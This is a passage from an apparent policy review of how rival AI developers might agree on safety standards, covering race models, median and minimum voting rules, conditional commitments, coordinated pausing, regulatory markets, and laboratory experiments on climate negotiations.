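| Cap on capability research | Risk if all three keep to it | Risk if only one does | What the other two then spend |
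|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 68% | 46% |
| 5% | 40% | 65% | 44% |
| 0.06% | 6% | 57% | 35% |

If only one of the three developers keeps to the cap, the reduction is 27% to 30% of what it would be if the cap bound all three. The other two also slow down, but only part of the way.

UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a more hopeful result from the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

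In Gan's model, when one developer slows down slightly, its rivals become likelier to win, and their response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is large, they now have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they slow down too. If it is small, they speed up, mainly because an extra month's lead now improves their odds by more than before. With three developers, the dividing line is a prize worth three times a developer's basic value, which is exactly the size Gan assumes. A voluntary pledge could therefore help or backfire, depending on the size of the prize, which nobody knows.

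### Does greater danger make developers more careful?

Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk of disaster rules out a permanent race between two firms. Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in a model of rivals deciding when to deploy AGI. In that model, the worse a catastrophe would be, the wider the range of conditions in which the rivals deploy even though they should expect to end up worse off.

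The two models differ mainly in what a firm's own restraint achieves. In Tan's model, both rivals bear the cost of a catastrophe, so the risk cancels out when a firm compares deploying with waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on the most capable system, so the leading firm reduces it by pausing, at least until its rival catches up. A binding rule becomes more valuable as the danger grows if Tan is right about how developers see their choice, but is most valuable at intermediate levels of danger if Fudenberg and Koh are right.

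Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader needs to know what its rival will do. In one of their examples, a firm slightly ahead slows down until its rival draws level. If the rival then slows down too, both stay at the safety threshold. If the rival races regardless, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That loss is small but enough to make a profit-maximising firm keep racing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which firms can see each other stop but aren't certain that the other is rational. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race for ever is roughly proportional to the square of the odds that a rival is irrational, so halving those odds would cut that chance to about a quarter of its previous level.

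The timing of an agreement also affects how much restraint firms want. Suppose, as in the earlier hypothetical, that racing adds 10% a year to profits and safety advances at half the maximum speed. Suppose also that the hazard beyond the threshold is 8% a year and firms discount the future at 15% a year. Two tied firms at the threshold value staying there at 10 times their current annual profit, and racing at 7.7 times. But if they are already beyond it, they have to pause until safety catches up, and during the pause the risk continues while their profits stop growing. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, once these firms have raced beyond the threshold for about 2.3 years, they would need to pause for about as long, and any longer pause is worse for both than racing for ever. If they voted on a standard after that, both could honestly vote against the pause, although they would have supported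 restraint earlier.

### Developers that stay outside

Gan compares a race with a rule that binds everyone, but doesn't consider a developer that stays outside the rule while the rest are bound by it. The figures in the table below are calculated from Gan's payoff formula and don't appear in the paper. They assume that members keep to 0.06% and that outsiders choose whatever speed is best for them. Payoffs are multiples of a developer's basic value, and the figures for two members are approximate.

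| Developers that join | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 6% | 1.6 | – |
| Two | about 17% | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| One | 57% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| None | 75% | – | 0.5 |

If the other two join, a developer gets 2.7 by staying out and 1.6 by joining. If only one other joins, it gets 1.0 by staying out and 0.8 by joining. If neither joins, it gets 0.5 by staying out and 0.4 by joining. This three-player game is again a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by staying out whatever the others do, but all three would get more than three times as much under a universal rule as in a race.

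A lone outsider also slows down, spending only 3% to 5% of its compute on capability research, which limits the damage it does. Its rivals are almost three years behind, so going faster would barely improve its odds of winning and would increase a risk it shares. Two outsiders are far more dangerous because they race each other.

The outsider gains about 1.1 by refusing, which is more than a developer's entire basic value. No ordinary fine would offset that. But if one refusal would end the agreement, refusing would cut the developer's payoff from 1.6 to 0.5, and all three would join. Members might respond less drastically by voting again for a faster speed, which would shrink the outsider's lead and probably much of its gain.

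Weitzman calls participation a "truly critical issue" for the carbon price as well. He proposes taxing imports from countries that refuse it, and cites calculations by the economist William Nordhaus suggesting that a price of $25 per tonne and a 5% tariff on outsiders' goods would persuade most large emitters to join. AI developers can't impose tariffs, but governments or suppliers could make it harder for developers outside the agreement to buy chips or sell to customers. That would be hardest to do to a developer in another country with its own chips and customers, and Gan's model doesn't include foreign rivals.

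### Limiting speed or requiring safety work

Developers could agree on a minimum share of compute for safety, but Gan's results suggest that this would reduce risk much less than a limit on speed. In the main scenario, the three developers each devote 5% of their compute to safety, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. A rule that raises this share to 25% lowers the risk to 53.6%. Limiting speed alone, with the safety share left at 5%, lowers it to 5.8%. If developers adopt the 25% rule and also agree on the best common speed, it falls to 4.1%.

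The safety requirement reduces risk by less than it otherwise would because developers respond by putting more compute into capability research. Once safety work has made the systems less dangerous, a month's delay removes less risk, so developers have less reason to slow down. When they must spend 25% of their compute on safety, they spend the other 75% on capability research and leave none for customers.

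Developers in Gan's model abandon their customers only because the payoffs leave out revenue during the takeoff period. Real developers would not do this, so the response in the model is probably too large. In another calculation, Gan makes safety research 1.5 times as productive and keeps the safety share the same. The risk would fall from 75% to 51% if developers kept their speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 59%.

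Fudenberg and Koh find the reverse, that faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain. Their firms face no risk as long as they stay at the safety threshold, and the faster the threshold advances, the less growth they give up by staying there. In Gan's model, every speed carries some risk. An agreement to share safety research could therefore slow the race or speed it up, depending on whether there is a safe pace that developers can recognise and keep to.

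The effect of a standard also depends on where the compute for extra safety work comes from. In Gan's model, developers can divert it from serving customers and keep racing. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, resources go to either speed or safety, so requiring more safety would leave less for speed. Gan's model may be closer for a developer with a large consumer business, and the other model for one short of chips.

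A limit on speed would be hard to enforce. The rule in Gan's model caps capability research, which an auditor would have to distinguish from safety research and work for customers. The best cap is so low that a developer could break it by mislabelling a tiny fraction of its compute. Moving 1% of that compute from customer work to research would multiply the research budget by about 18. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits, sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

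Developers respond to a safety requirement by changing their speed, so their preferences over speed and safety aren't separable, and they would do better to vote on packages that combine a speed limit with a safety share. The package with the larger safety share may not be the stricter one. In Gan's figures, a package with a 5% safety share and a strict speed limit carries about a tenth of the risk of one with a 25% safety share and no speed limit.

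## Other designs for agreeing a standard

A median vote may set a level that some developers won't accept and that leaves the public badly protected. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several other ways for rivals to bind one another. Some still set one level for everyone. Others let developers do different amounts of safety work, put a price on that work, or specify when everyone has to stop.

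Most of the examples below use the five developers with peaks of 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10. As before, each gains $42 million for every one-level rise in the industry's average, and those with lower peaks have higher costs.

### The minimum rule

Under the minimum rule, each developer proposes a level and the lowest proposal binds them all. A group that needs unanimous agreement gets the same result if its chair raises the level step by step and stops at the first objection. Developers reveal only their peaks, the levels they most prefer, and have no reason to misstate them. The developer with the lowest peak gets the level it wants by proposing it. Any other developer can change the result only by proposing a level below that one, which moves the result further from its own peak.

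The five developers end up at level 1. Compared with no safety work at all, each gains between $21 million (the peak-1 developer) and $40 million (the peak-10 developer). But without any agreement each would do a fifth of its peak, and those levels already average 1, so the rule adds nothing to the industry's total. It moves work from developers with lower costs to developers with higher costs, and the developers with peaks of 1, 3 and 4 earn less than they would with no agreement.

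Most real standards are floors that companies may exceed. With a floor of 1, the developers with peaks of 7 and 10 would still do 1.4 and 2, raising the average to 1.28. But the peak-1 developer would then prefer to leave the work to them. Its best proposal is 0.2, which it would do anyway, so the agreement would change nothing. The median rule gives 4 whether the standard is a floor or an exact level, because only the peak-1 developer's favourite changes.

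The most reluctant member decides the level, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. If the peak-1 developer stayed out, the other four would agree on 3 and the industry's average would be 2.44. The peak-3 developer would earn the same as with no agreement, and the other three members would earn more. The outsider would gain the most, with its earnings rising from $41 million to $102 million, so each member would like to be the one that stays out.

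### Conditional commitments

A developer that fears free-riding can make its own work depend on what the others do. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) studies a simple version in which each party offers to contribute if at least *k* parties contribute in total. If four developers name 2, 3, 4 and 4 and the fifth refuses, those four must contribute, because four contributors satisfy all their conditions. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) lets contributions vary in size, so that a party can offer *x* units if the total reaches *y*.

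The table shows how the five developers might use such offers. Each submits a small offer and a larger one, and the conditions refer to the industry's average level.

| Developer's peak | Offer if the average reaches 2 | Offer if the average reaches 4 | Earnings without an agreement | Earnings if the average reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | $41 million | $147 million |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | $39 million | $105 million |
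| 4 | 2 | 4 | $39 million | $84 million |
| 7 | 2.5 | 5 | $36 million | $93 million |
| 10 | 3.5 | 7 | $34 million | $65 million |

A mediator starts with every developer's larger offer and checks the conditions. If a condition fails, the mediator replaces that offer with the developer's smaller one and checks again, until all the remaining conditions hold. Here the larger offers average exactly 4, so they all become binding. The average is the same as under the median rule, but the developers whose safety work is cheaper do more of it. Together the five earn $494 million, compared with $226 million when everyone has to meet level 4.

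No developer can gain by cutting its own offers. If the peak-10 developer withdrew its larger offer, the average would fall below 4, everyone else would drop to their smaller offers, and it would earn $58 million instead of $65 million. If it withdrew both offers, the agreement would collapse and it would earn $34 million. The peak-1 developer, which refuses any common level in this example, gains the most.

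Developers don't have to report their costs. A developer can avoid risk by making only offers that would leave it better off than without an agreement whenever the offer's condition holds. Reischmann and Oechssler call such offers unexploitable. They prove that if parties keep revising their offers and always choose unexploitable ones, every stable outcome is efficient, meaning that no change could help one party without hurting another.

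*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes the same approach for climate policy, with laws instead of a treaty. In its example, country A offers to cut one tonne for every two that the world cuts, up to 10 billion tonnes a year. Countries B, C and D then each pass a law offering to cut 8 billion if the world total reaches 30 billion. The four offers add up to 34 billion, so all of them become binding. If D repealed its law, the total would fall to 26 billion and the other countries' obligations would lapse. This gives each country a reason not to leave, but a single departure can end all the commitments.

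Heitzig and colleagues cite a proof that also covers negotiated offers. If no group of parties could gain by changing their offers together, then no party is worse off than without an agreement and no joint gains remain. The proof requires that each party prefers others to do more. Rivalry among AI developers often strengthens that preference, because a developer that wants to raise its rivals' costs also wants them to do more testing. Rivalry would break the condition if the extra work made the rivals' products more attractive to customers.

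The proof doesn't predict how the parties will share the work. The peak-10 developer could announce that it will do 5 at most. If the others then lowered their condition to an average of 3.6, the peak-10 developer would earn $99 million, and the others would still do better than with no agreement. Each developer therefore has a reason to hold out for a smaller share. Heitzig and colleagues note that early movers may gain an advantage by setting the agenda, while parties that already act unconditionally have less to offer. An AI developer that already tests thoroughly without any agreement thus has less bargaining power.

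Simulated countries in a simple pollution game learned their offers by trial and error. They did clearly better than without the mechanism but didn't reach the equilibria that the theory predicts. Heitzig and colleagues suspect that the learning algorithm is the reason the countries fell short. Their results from a fuller climate model were mixed, and all the simulations assumed that countries kept their promises.

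For AI, the website AI Lab Watch recommends conditional commitments for measures that would be costly and ineffective if only one developer took them. Under its proposal, a developer would promise to act if assured that all other frontier developers will, and would explain what counts as assurance. Requiring every developer to take part gives each one a veto, so a condition that needs only a certain average or number of participants is safer.

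Several developers have adopted a different kind of promise, which a 2024 explainer from the Carnegie Endowment calls an if-then commitment. The developer promises to delay any model that has a certain dangerous capability until certain protections are in place. This promise applies whatever rivals do, so a developer that keeps it may be alone in accepting the expense and delay. A developer could combine the two kinds by promising stricter protections for a dangerous model if its rivals promise the same.

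### Individual pledges with review

Under pledge and review, each party announces what it will do, and the parties regularly compare results and pledge again. The Paris climate agreement works roughly this way. Heitzig and colleagues argue that large polluters persistently free-ride because most of its pledges are unconditional. Very few countries have made pledges that depend on what others do, and most of those pledges are too vague to matter.

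If the review has no consequences, the five developers will pledge what they would have done anyway, and the average will be 1. The economist Bård Harstad has modelled a stronger procedure. The pledges take effect only if the parties accept the whole set, so a party that pledges too little risks having the set rejected. If this risk led each developer to value every other developer's gain at a quarter of its own, each would pledge two-fifths of its peak, and the average would rise to 2.

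The main attraction of pledges is that joining costs almost nothing. But a pledge reveals little, because reviewers can't judge whether it is ambitious without knowing the developer's costs, which the developer has a reason to exaggerate. A developer that beats its pledge may also face pressure to promise more next time. This ratchet effect makes low pledges the safest choice.

### Payments between developers

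The economist Hal Varian proposed a compensation mechanism in 1994 for parties whose actions affect one another. In an invented example, developer A's testing also protects B, because an accident at A would damage the whole industry. Each level of testing is worth 1 to A, and reaching level *L* costs A *L*²/2, so A alone would stop at level 1. B's benefit is 9*L* − *L*²/2. Their combined net benefit is highest at level 5, where a small increase in testing would be worth 1 per unit to A and 4 per unit to B, equal to the 5 per unit it would cost A.

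Each developer first names a price per level. B's number determines what A receives for each level above 1, and A's number determines what B pays. A also pays a fine if the two numbers differ. A then decides how much to test.

In equilibrium, both name 4. A can't raise its income by naming a higher price, because its number affects only B's bill, so it matches B's number to avoid the fine. B can't lower the price it pays by naming 3, because its number affects only what A receives. If B did name 3, A would stop at level 4, and B would lose a level of testing worth 4.5 for which it would have paid 4. With both prices at 4, A tests up to level 5 and receives 16 from B, and each is 8 better off than without the mechanism.

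The payments balance, and a regulator can run the mechanism without knowing anyone's costs, but the developers need to know each other's. B can choose its price well only if it can predict how much testing A would do at each price, and A has to predict B's choice in turn. Varian designed the mechanism for parties that know one another's circumstances, whereas AI developers keep their costs and unreleased models secret. Pivotal payments can work when costs are secret, but they can leave some parties worse off than if they had refused to take part.

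### A fee on cooperation

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes funding safety research from deals between developers. The proposal extends Tan's model, in which rivals sometimes deploy AGI even though they should expect to end up worse off. Kapelko aims to shrink and eventually eliminate the range of conditions in which that happens.

In one design, a neutral matchmaker finds developers whose computing power, data or research results complement each other, and arranges for them to share these. The developers pay a fee for each deal, which the matchmaker spends on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Faster progress in alignment research makes deployment safer.

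Cooperation also speeds up the race, so the fee has to cover the extra danger. Economists call a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to others a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. Kapelko's formula for the fee is

λe^(−λτ) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/μ.

The last factor is how much sooner the deal makes deployment happen. In it, *k* is the factor by which the deal multiplies the two developers' combined value, and μ is the rate at which that value normally grows. λ is the speed of safety research and τ is the time spent on it before deployment, so each year of lost research lowers the chance of a safe deployment by λe^(−λτ). *D* is the damage from a catastrophe.

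Suppose that two developers worth $500 billion each can raise their value by 2% by sharing, and that their value grows by 40% a year. The deal is then worth $20 billion and brings deployment forward by a tenth of a year. If safety research lasts five years and λ is 0.2, each lost year lowers the chance of a safe deployment by about 7 percentage points. If an unsafe deployment would cause $1 trillion in damage, the fee is about $7.4 billion, so the developers still gain from the deal.

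Kapelko expects such gains to far exceed any reasonable fee. In this example, though, the fee exceeds the gain once the damage is more than about $2.7 trillion, and a catastrophe that killed many people could do far more damage than that. The developers would then refuse the deal, which would protect the public from a faster race but leave the research fund empty.

Developers will also join only if a deal through the matchmaker costs less than a direct one. Kapelko assumes that direct deals are expensive, because developers must find assets that fit together, write contracts without revealing secrets and check compliance. Two developers that have already met through the matchmaker could deal directly next time to avoid the fee. The matchmaker would exclude them from later deals if it found out, which deters them as long as those deals are worth more than the fee saved.

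The proof that the dangerous range eventually closes also assumes that deals keep arriving at some minimum rate, that the fee and the effectiveness of the research it buys stay constant, and that the developer that deploys later gets less than half of the market's value. Most importantly, it assumes that the funded research does not improve AI capabilities too much. Above a critical degree of overlap between safety and capability work, no number of deals lets safety catch up in time. In a stricter version of the calculation, expanding the matchmaker eventually backfires at any overlap above zero. The matchmaker also has to start early, because a leading developer might otherwise deploy before the fund has had much effect.

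The formula needs estimates of λ and *D*, for which Kapelko concedes there is no accepted measure. It also depends on *k*, which the developers know best and would want to understate. Kapelko would have the participants vote on the fee, and they could delegate their votes to experts. This brings back the original difficulty of rivals voting on a number when each pays less if it is low. Government AI programmes could also ignore the matchmaker.

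### The price of compute

A government or a large supplier could influence developers by changing what developers pay for compute, without asking them to reveal anything. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning a race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster.

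When developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes disaster less likely only if θ > α/β. Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve as developers spend more compute on each, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a better-performing system safe. If α and β are both one half, the threshold for θ is 1. Doubling a developer's compute for both purposes then lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 29% if θ is 2, so a higher price helps, but raises them by about 19% if θ is 0.5, so a higher price does harm.

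Jensen and colleagues also considered charging developers different prices. A large enough subsidy for one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. Smaller subsidies can have the opposite effect by intensifying the race. Helping a developer that is only slightly more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes disaster more likely.

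The model assumes that whoever sets the prices can see how productive and how cautious each developer is. But every developer would claim to be the cautious one to get a subsidy. The most reliable version of the policy also gives the whole industry to one company, which creates dangers the model leaves out.

### A shared trigger for pausing

Developers that can't agree on how much safety work to do might still agree on what should make them all pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme that starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. Other developers then learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models. During the pause, the first developer investigates the failure and adds protections, and work resumes only once the models meet a safety threshold. The scheme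 has four versions, which differ in who controls these steps.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Agreement among developers | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contract penalties | The developers together |
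| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor is the most promising compromise between what would help and what developers might accept, and that the law should eventually require pauses.

As in Gan's model, a developer loses much less by delaying with its competitors than by delaying alone, so it risks less by admitting that it has found a dangerous capability. But it would still lose revenue, and it can avoid that by training its models to pass the tests. Alaga and Schuett suggest secret test questions and long evaluations with human testers to make this harder.

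A developer may also want a pause that isn't needed. Alaga and Schuett warn that the leader could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and that a developer lagging behind could do so to catch up. Transparent testing and whistleblower protection would make this riskier. A shared auditor would help more, since no developer would then control the result.

The scheme doesn't remove the disagreement about strictness, because the developers still have to choose the threshold at which a model fails. Alaga and Schuett leave that threshold open, along with the definition of a similar model. If the developers could agree on a scale of danger, they could use the median rule to choose the threshold. Under the scheme, a developer could also keep improving its algorithms during a pause and make a sudden leap when it ended.

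Competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing with one another to pause, so Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could make separate commitments to an auditor or an industry body. A contract may not be enough, because a developer can choose to pay the penalty instead of pausing. They therefore recommend tying penalties to revenue. They acknowledge that the case for the scheme's benefits rests on plausible reasoning, with no empirical evidence yet.

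### Voluntary agreements with sanctions

Another approach is to punish only the developers that sign an agreement and then break it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a model where pairs of developers race for a large prize. At every step, a developer either takes precautions, which take time and money, or skips them and moves faster. A winner that skipped precautions may lose everything in a disaster. The simulated population had 100 developers, which tended to copy the strategies of more successful ones.

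If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, two careful developers do better than two careless ones when the chance of disaster is above about 33%. But carelessness still spreads when the chance is below about 78%. Punishing everyone who skips precautions can prevent this between 33% and 78%, but it can also suppress risk-taking below 33%, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model.

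Han and colleagues therefore let each pair of developers decide beforehand whether to commit to precautions. The commitment holds only if both agree. If a developer commits and then cheats, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down, and a rival that does this also bears some loss. A developer that refuses to commit can skip precautions without a penalty.

In much of the risk range between 33% and 78%, the most successful strategy is to commit, take precautions if the rival has also committed, skip them if it hasn't, and punish cheats. A developer that refuses to commit then faces a careless rival, so it no longer gains by refusing. At low risk, developers mostly refuse and race, which is also the best choice by the model's measure of joint benefit. These results don't require anyone to estimate the risk in advance. They do require effective punishment, because some developers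 commit and then cheat if punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat.

The model's definition of a good outcome is too narrow for catastrophic risks. It counts only the racers' payoffs, and a disaster destroys only the careless developer's winnings, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. The commitments also involve only two developers at a time. If five developers each skipped precautions whenever anyone refused to commit, one refusal would make the other four careless. Han and colleagues expect similar results for larger groups but leave group commitments to future research.

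### A level set by an outside body

Finally, a regulator or another outside body could choose the level and ask developers only for evidence about risks and costs. This body can take account of people who have no vote, and developers in its jurisdiction can't refuse to take part. But the developers hold most of the evidence and may disclose only what helps them.

The body can sometimes get around this by treating a withheld test result as a bad sign. Suppose every developer wants a lax standard and has a test result between 0 (safe) and 10 (dangerous), which it can withhold but not fake. If the body assumes a missing result is average, or 5, every developer with a lower result will publish it. The missing results must then lie between 5 and 10, so the body assumes 7.5, and developers below 7.5 publish too. This continues until only the most dangerous results are missing.

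The argument fails if a developer can plausibly claim that it never ran the test. To prevent this, the body would have to require the test or send its own evaluators. The argument also fails for the cost of a delay, because auditors can't check it.

The body also needs someone to check compliance. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies regulatory markets, in which a government sets targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet the targets. The regulators choose whether to pay for good detection methods, and the companies see this choice before deciding how careful to be.

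Bova and colleagues warn against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. If a regulator has good methods, companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and earns nothing. A regulator with poor methods also catches nobody and earns nothing, but it saves the expense of good methods. They recommend paying a regulator unless it misses something it should have found. If good methods cost 1 and the government pays 5, a regulator with good methods earns 4, while one that saves the money loses the payment once its failure comes to light. The government must be able to discover such failures itself, and for a catastrophic risk it must do so before the disaster.

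An outside body could also set a minimum and let developers vote for something stricter, as the phantom proposals described earlier allow.

### How the designs compare

The levels in this table refer to the five-developer example.

| Design | Is honesty in a developer's interest? | How strict is the result? | Who would join? | What does someone need to know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rule | Yes, if preferences are single-peaked | 4 | Peaks 7 and 10; peaks 3 and 4 only if a refusal ends the agreement | Each developer's own peak |
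| Minimum rule | Yes, even with some preferences that break the median rule | 1, or no change if the standard is a floor | Peaks 1, 3 and 4 earn less than with no agreement | Each developer's own peak |
| Conditional commitments | Offers can be free of risk, but holding out for a smaller share can pay | Average of 4 in the example schedule | All five gain | Own costs, and proof of what the others do |
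| Pledges with review | No, low pledges are safest | Average of 1, or 2 if the parties can reject weak pledges | Probably all, because joining costs little | Reviewers need to know costs |
| Compensation mechanism | Yes, if the parties know one another's costs | The best level for the parties together | Both gain in the two-developer example | One another's costs and benefits |
| Pigouvian matchmaker | No, understating a deal's value lowers the fee | Sets no level, but funds safety research | Pairs that gain more than the fee | Damage from a catastrophe, speed of safety research, overlap with capability work |
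| Compute pricing | No reports needed, but subsidies reward claims of caution | Depends on how hard better systems are to make safe | Everyone who buys compute | How safety and performance respond to compute |
| Coordinated pausing | Only partly, since developers may hide failures or trigger needless pauses | Depends on the threshold | Developers that trust the auditor and see their main rivals join | Reliable tests and a definition of similar models |
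| Voluntary agreements with sanctions | Yes, if punishment is effective | Careful at moderate and high risk, careless at low risk | Most developers at moderate risk | Who has broken a commitment |
| Level set by an outside body | Often for test results, rarely for costs | Whatever the body chooses | Compulsory within its jurisdiction | Risks, costs and compliance |

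## Laboratory experiments on voting, commitments and races

The designs described so far work as predicted only if the parties recognise their own interests and act on them. Economists test this by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of the situations the designs address. No published experiment appears to have asked competitors to set a common safety level by a median vote, but several have studied parts of the problem, such as agreeing on one minimum for everyone, voting honestly on a number, or racing against a rival who may be careless.

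### Negotiating one minimum for everyone

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested Weitzman's idea that negotiators do better when they bargain over a single number that binds them all. In 2018 they ran sessions of about 90 minutes at the University of Munich with 500 people, most of them in their twenties, who earned about €20 on average.

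Participants played in groups of four, in which member A started with 200 units of money, B with 120, C with 100 and D with 80. Each unit a member invested in a group project paid 0.4 units to A, 0.4 to B, 0.8 to C and 0.6 to D. Anyone who invested alone lost money, since even C got back only 0.8 per unit. But if each of the four invested one more unit, A paid 1 and got back 1.6. The group earned most when its investments totaled 300, because C and D gained nothing from any investment beyond that. If each member invested 75, A would end up with 245 instead of 200, and C with 265 instead of 100.

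Before investing, members decided whether to join a negotiation. Those who joined had three minutes to post and revise proposals that everyone could see. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, as countries did for the Paris agreement, and each member bound only itself. Others negotiated a complex common commitment, a list with a separate investment for each member, which took effect only if all the negotiators accepted it. Governments tried something similar for the Kyoto protocol. The remaining groups negotiated a uniform commitment. Each negotiator proposed a minimum investment, and the lowest proposal bound all the negotiators. This is the minimum rule, except that members could choose not to join.

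Each person played five rounds under one set of rules, with new partners each time, and the computer then picked one round for payment. The computer enforced commitments for 212 participants, while another 152 could break theirs freely. The table gives averages for everyone, including those who stayed out, as percentages of the investment that was best for the group.

| What members negotiated | Share who joined (enforced) | Commitment (enforced) | Investment (enforced) | Promise (not enforced) | Investment (not enforced) |
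|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 83% | 40% | 45% | 65% | 34% |
| Complex common commitment | 88% | 33% | 48% | 25% | 34% |
| Uniform common commitment | 82% | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% |

With enforcement, the uniform commitment produced almost twice as much investment as individual commitments. Schmidt and Ockenfels give two reasons. Under the uniform rule, the member with the lowest proposal can raise everyone's investment by raising that proposal, and no member has to invest more than the others who joined. Negotiators therefore committed to 89% of the best level on average, and to 96% when all four had joined, compared with 48% under individual commitments. The uniform rule also always ends in an agreement, because some proposal is always the lowest. Groups negotiating a complex commitment did nearly as well when they agreed (87%), but they agreed in only 43% of cases,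 since each member preferred a different split.

A control experiment with four identical members supports the second reason. Equal shares were the obvious split, and the complex commitment did about as well as the uniform one, with investments at 58% and 57% of the best level respectively. Under individual commitments, investments reached 41%.

Without enforcement, people negotiating individual commitments promised more than those whose promises were binding, 65% against 40%, but delivered only about half of what they promised. AI developers may fall similarly short of their voluntary pledges. Investment under the uniform commitment also fell a lot without enforcement, but it was still higher than under enforced commitments of the other two kinds.

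This is good evidence that a single number is easier to agree on than a list, but the experiment's design suited the minimum rule. C and D, the most reluctant members, would have liked all four members to invest 75, which was also best for the group, and A and B would have liked about 80. In the five-developer example, by contrast, the peaks run from 1 to 10, and the minimum rule gives a level of 1. In the experiment, a unit of investment also cost every member the same, so equal shares avoided the waste that a common level causes among developers with very different costs.

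Members could not misreport their costs, because the screen showed what each proposal would pay. They also had no rivals, so none of them gained from another member's expenses, whereas an AI developer might gain from a competitor's.

The temptation to stay out was also small. If A stayed out while the others still invested 75 each, it would end up with 290 instead of 245, a difference worth a few euros at most. Only about a fifth of participants stayed out. In Gan's model of the AI race, the outsider gains more than a developer's entire basic value, and the experiment can't show how many people, let alone companies, would resist a gain that large.

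Schmidt and Ockenfels warn against assuming that a new negotiating format would automatically raise cooperation outside the laboratory. They also accept that one unwilling country among 192 could keep a uniform minimum close to zero, so they suggest starting with a club of large economies and using tariffs and subsidies to draw in the others. In their experiment, a computer enforced commitments either perfectly or not at all. Enforcement among AI developers would probably fall somewhere in between, with inspectors who miss some breaches and penalties that a rich company might choose to pay. The experiment did not test partial enforcement of this kind.

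### A mock climate conference

The Munich participants negotiated anonymously by computer, and their instructions never mentioned the climate. Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, studied the question in a setting closer to real diplomacy. They worked with Model United Nations associations, whose student members simulate UN conferences, at six universities in Germany and Switzerland. Each university held a one-day climate conference with two committees of ten delegates. Both committees represented the same ten parties, including the United States, China, the EU, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Students were randomly assigned to a party and a committee.

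One committee set a non-binding goal for world emissions in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and each country that supported the resolution then chose its own binding cuts. The other negotiated a carbon price for the same three years, binding on every country that voted for it. A resolution needed five votes to pass. To make the results comparable, the organisers told all delegates to assume that a carbon price of zero would let emissions rise by 40%, $60 would hold them steady, $120 would cut them by 40% and $180 would cut them by 80%. Delegates were also to assume that a country that stayed out would emit 40% more.

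The committees that negotiated a price achieved significantly larger cuts for 2050. The other committees set equally ambitious worldwide goals, but the countries' own commitments fell short of them. Hofmann and colleagues were more surprised that significantly more countries joined the agreement when it set a common price. This was partly because fossil fuel exporters such as Russia and Saudi Arabia, which lose most when other countries adopt a high price, offered to join if the others kept the price low.

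A developer could join a safety agreement for the same reason. A median rule gives that developer less room to bargain than open negotiation does, since it submits one proposal like everyone else, but its proposal still lowers the median.

The higher participation is weaker evidence for a common price than it looks, because delegates in the price committees also learned that a border tax would accompany the price, which gave countries a reason to join. There were only twelve committees, and the delegates were playing roles. Their main material incentive was a cinema voucher worth about €10 for the best position paper, and none of them had to face voters who would pay more for petrol. Still, groups that talked face to face for a day reached the same ranking as strangers who typed messages to each other for three minutes.

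Other experiments suggest that voting on a minimum works less well when people can't stay out. Hofmann and colleagues describe a repeated game by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm in which everyone had to take part and the members' votes set a minimum contribution. The minimum rose over time and approached the best level in about 60% of the groups, but stayed low throughout in the other 40%. Hofmann and colleagues think compulsory membership may explain this, because a reluctant member who can't leave can keep the minimum low for everyone by proposing a low one. A law that forced all developers into a vote where the lowest proposal sets the standard would have the same weakness. If the median proposal set the standard instead, keeping it low would take a reluctant majority.

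People also accept a moderate minimum more readily than a demanding one. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl let people vote on an institution that would force its members to contribute everything they had. Groups formed it in roughly half of all cases, usually with everyone as a member. In two later experiments, a large majority voted for a minimum that had been fixed in advance at a moderate level, below the best one for the group. Pledges did worse in Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory test of the Paris agreement's "pledge and review" process, where they did not increase actual contributions over time.

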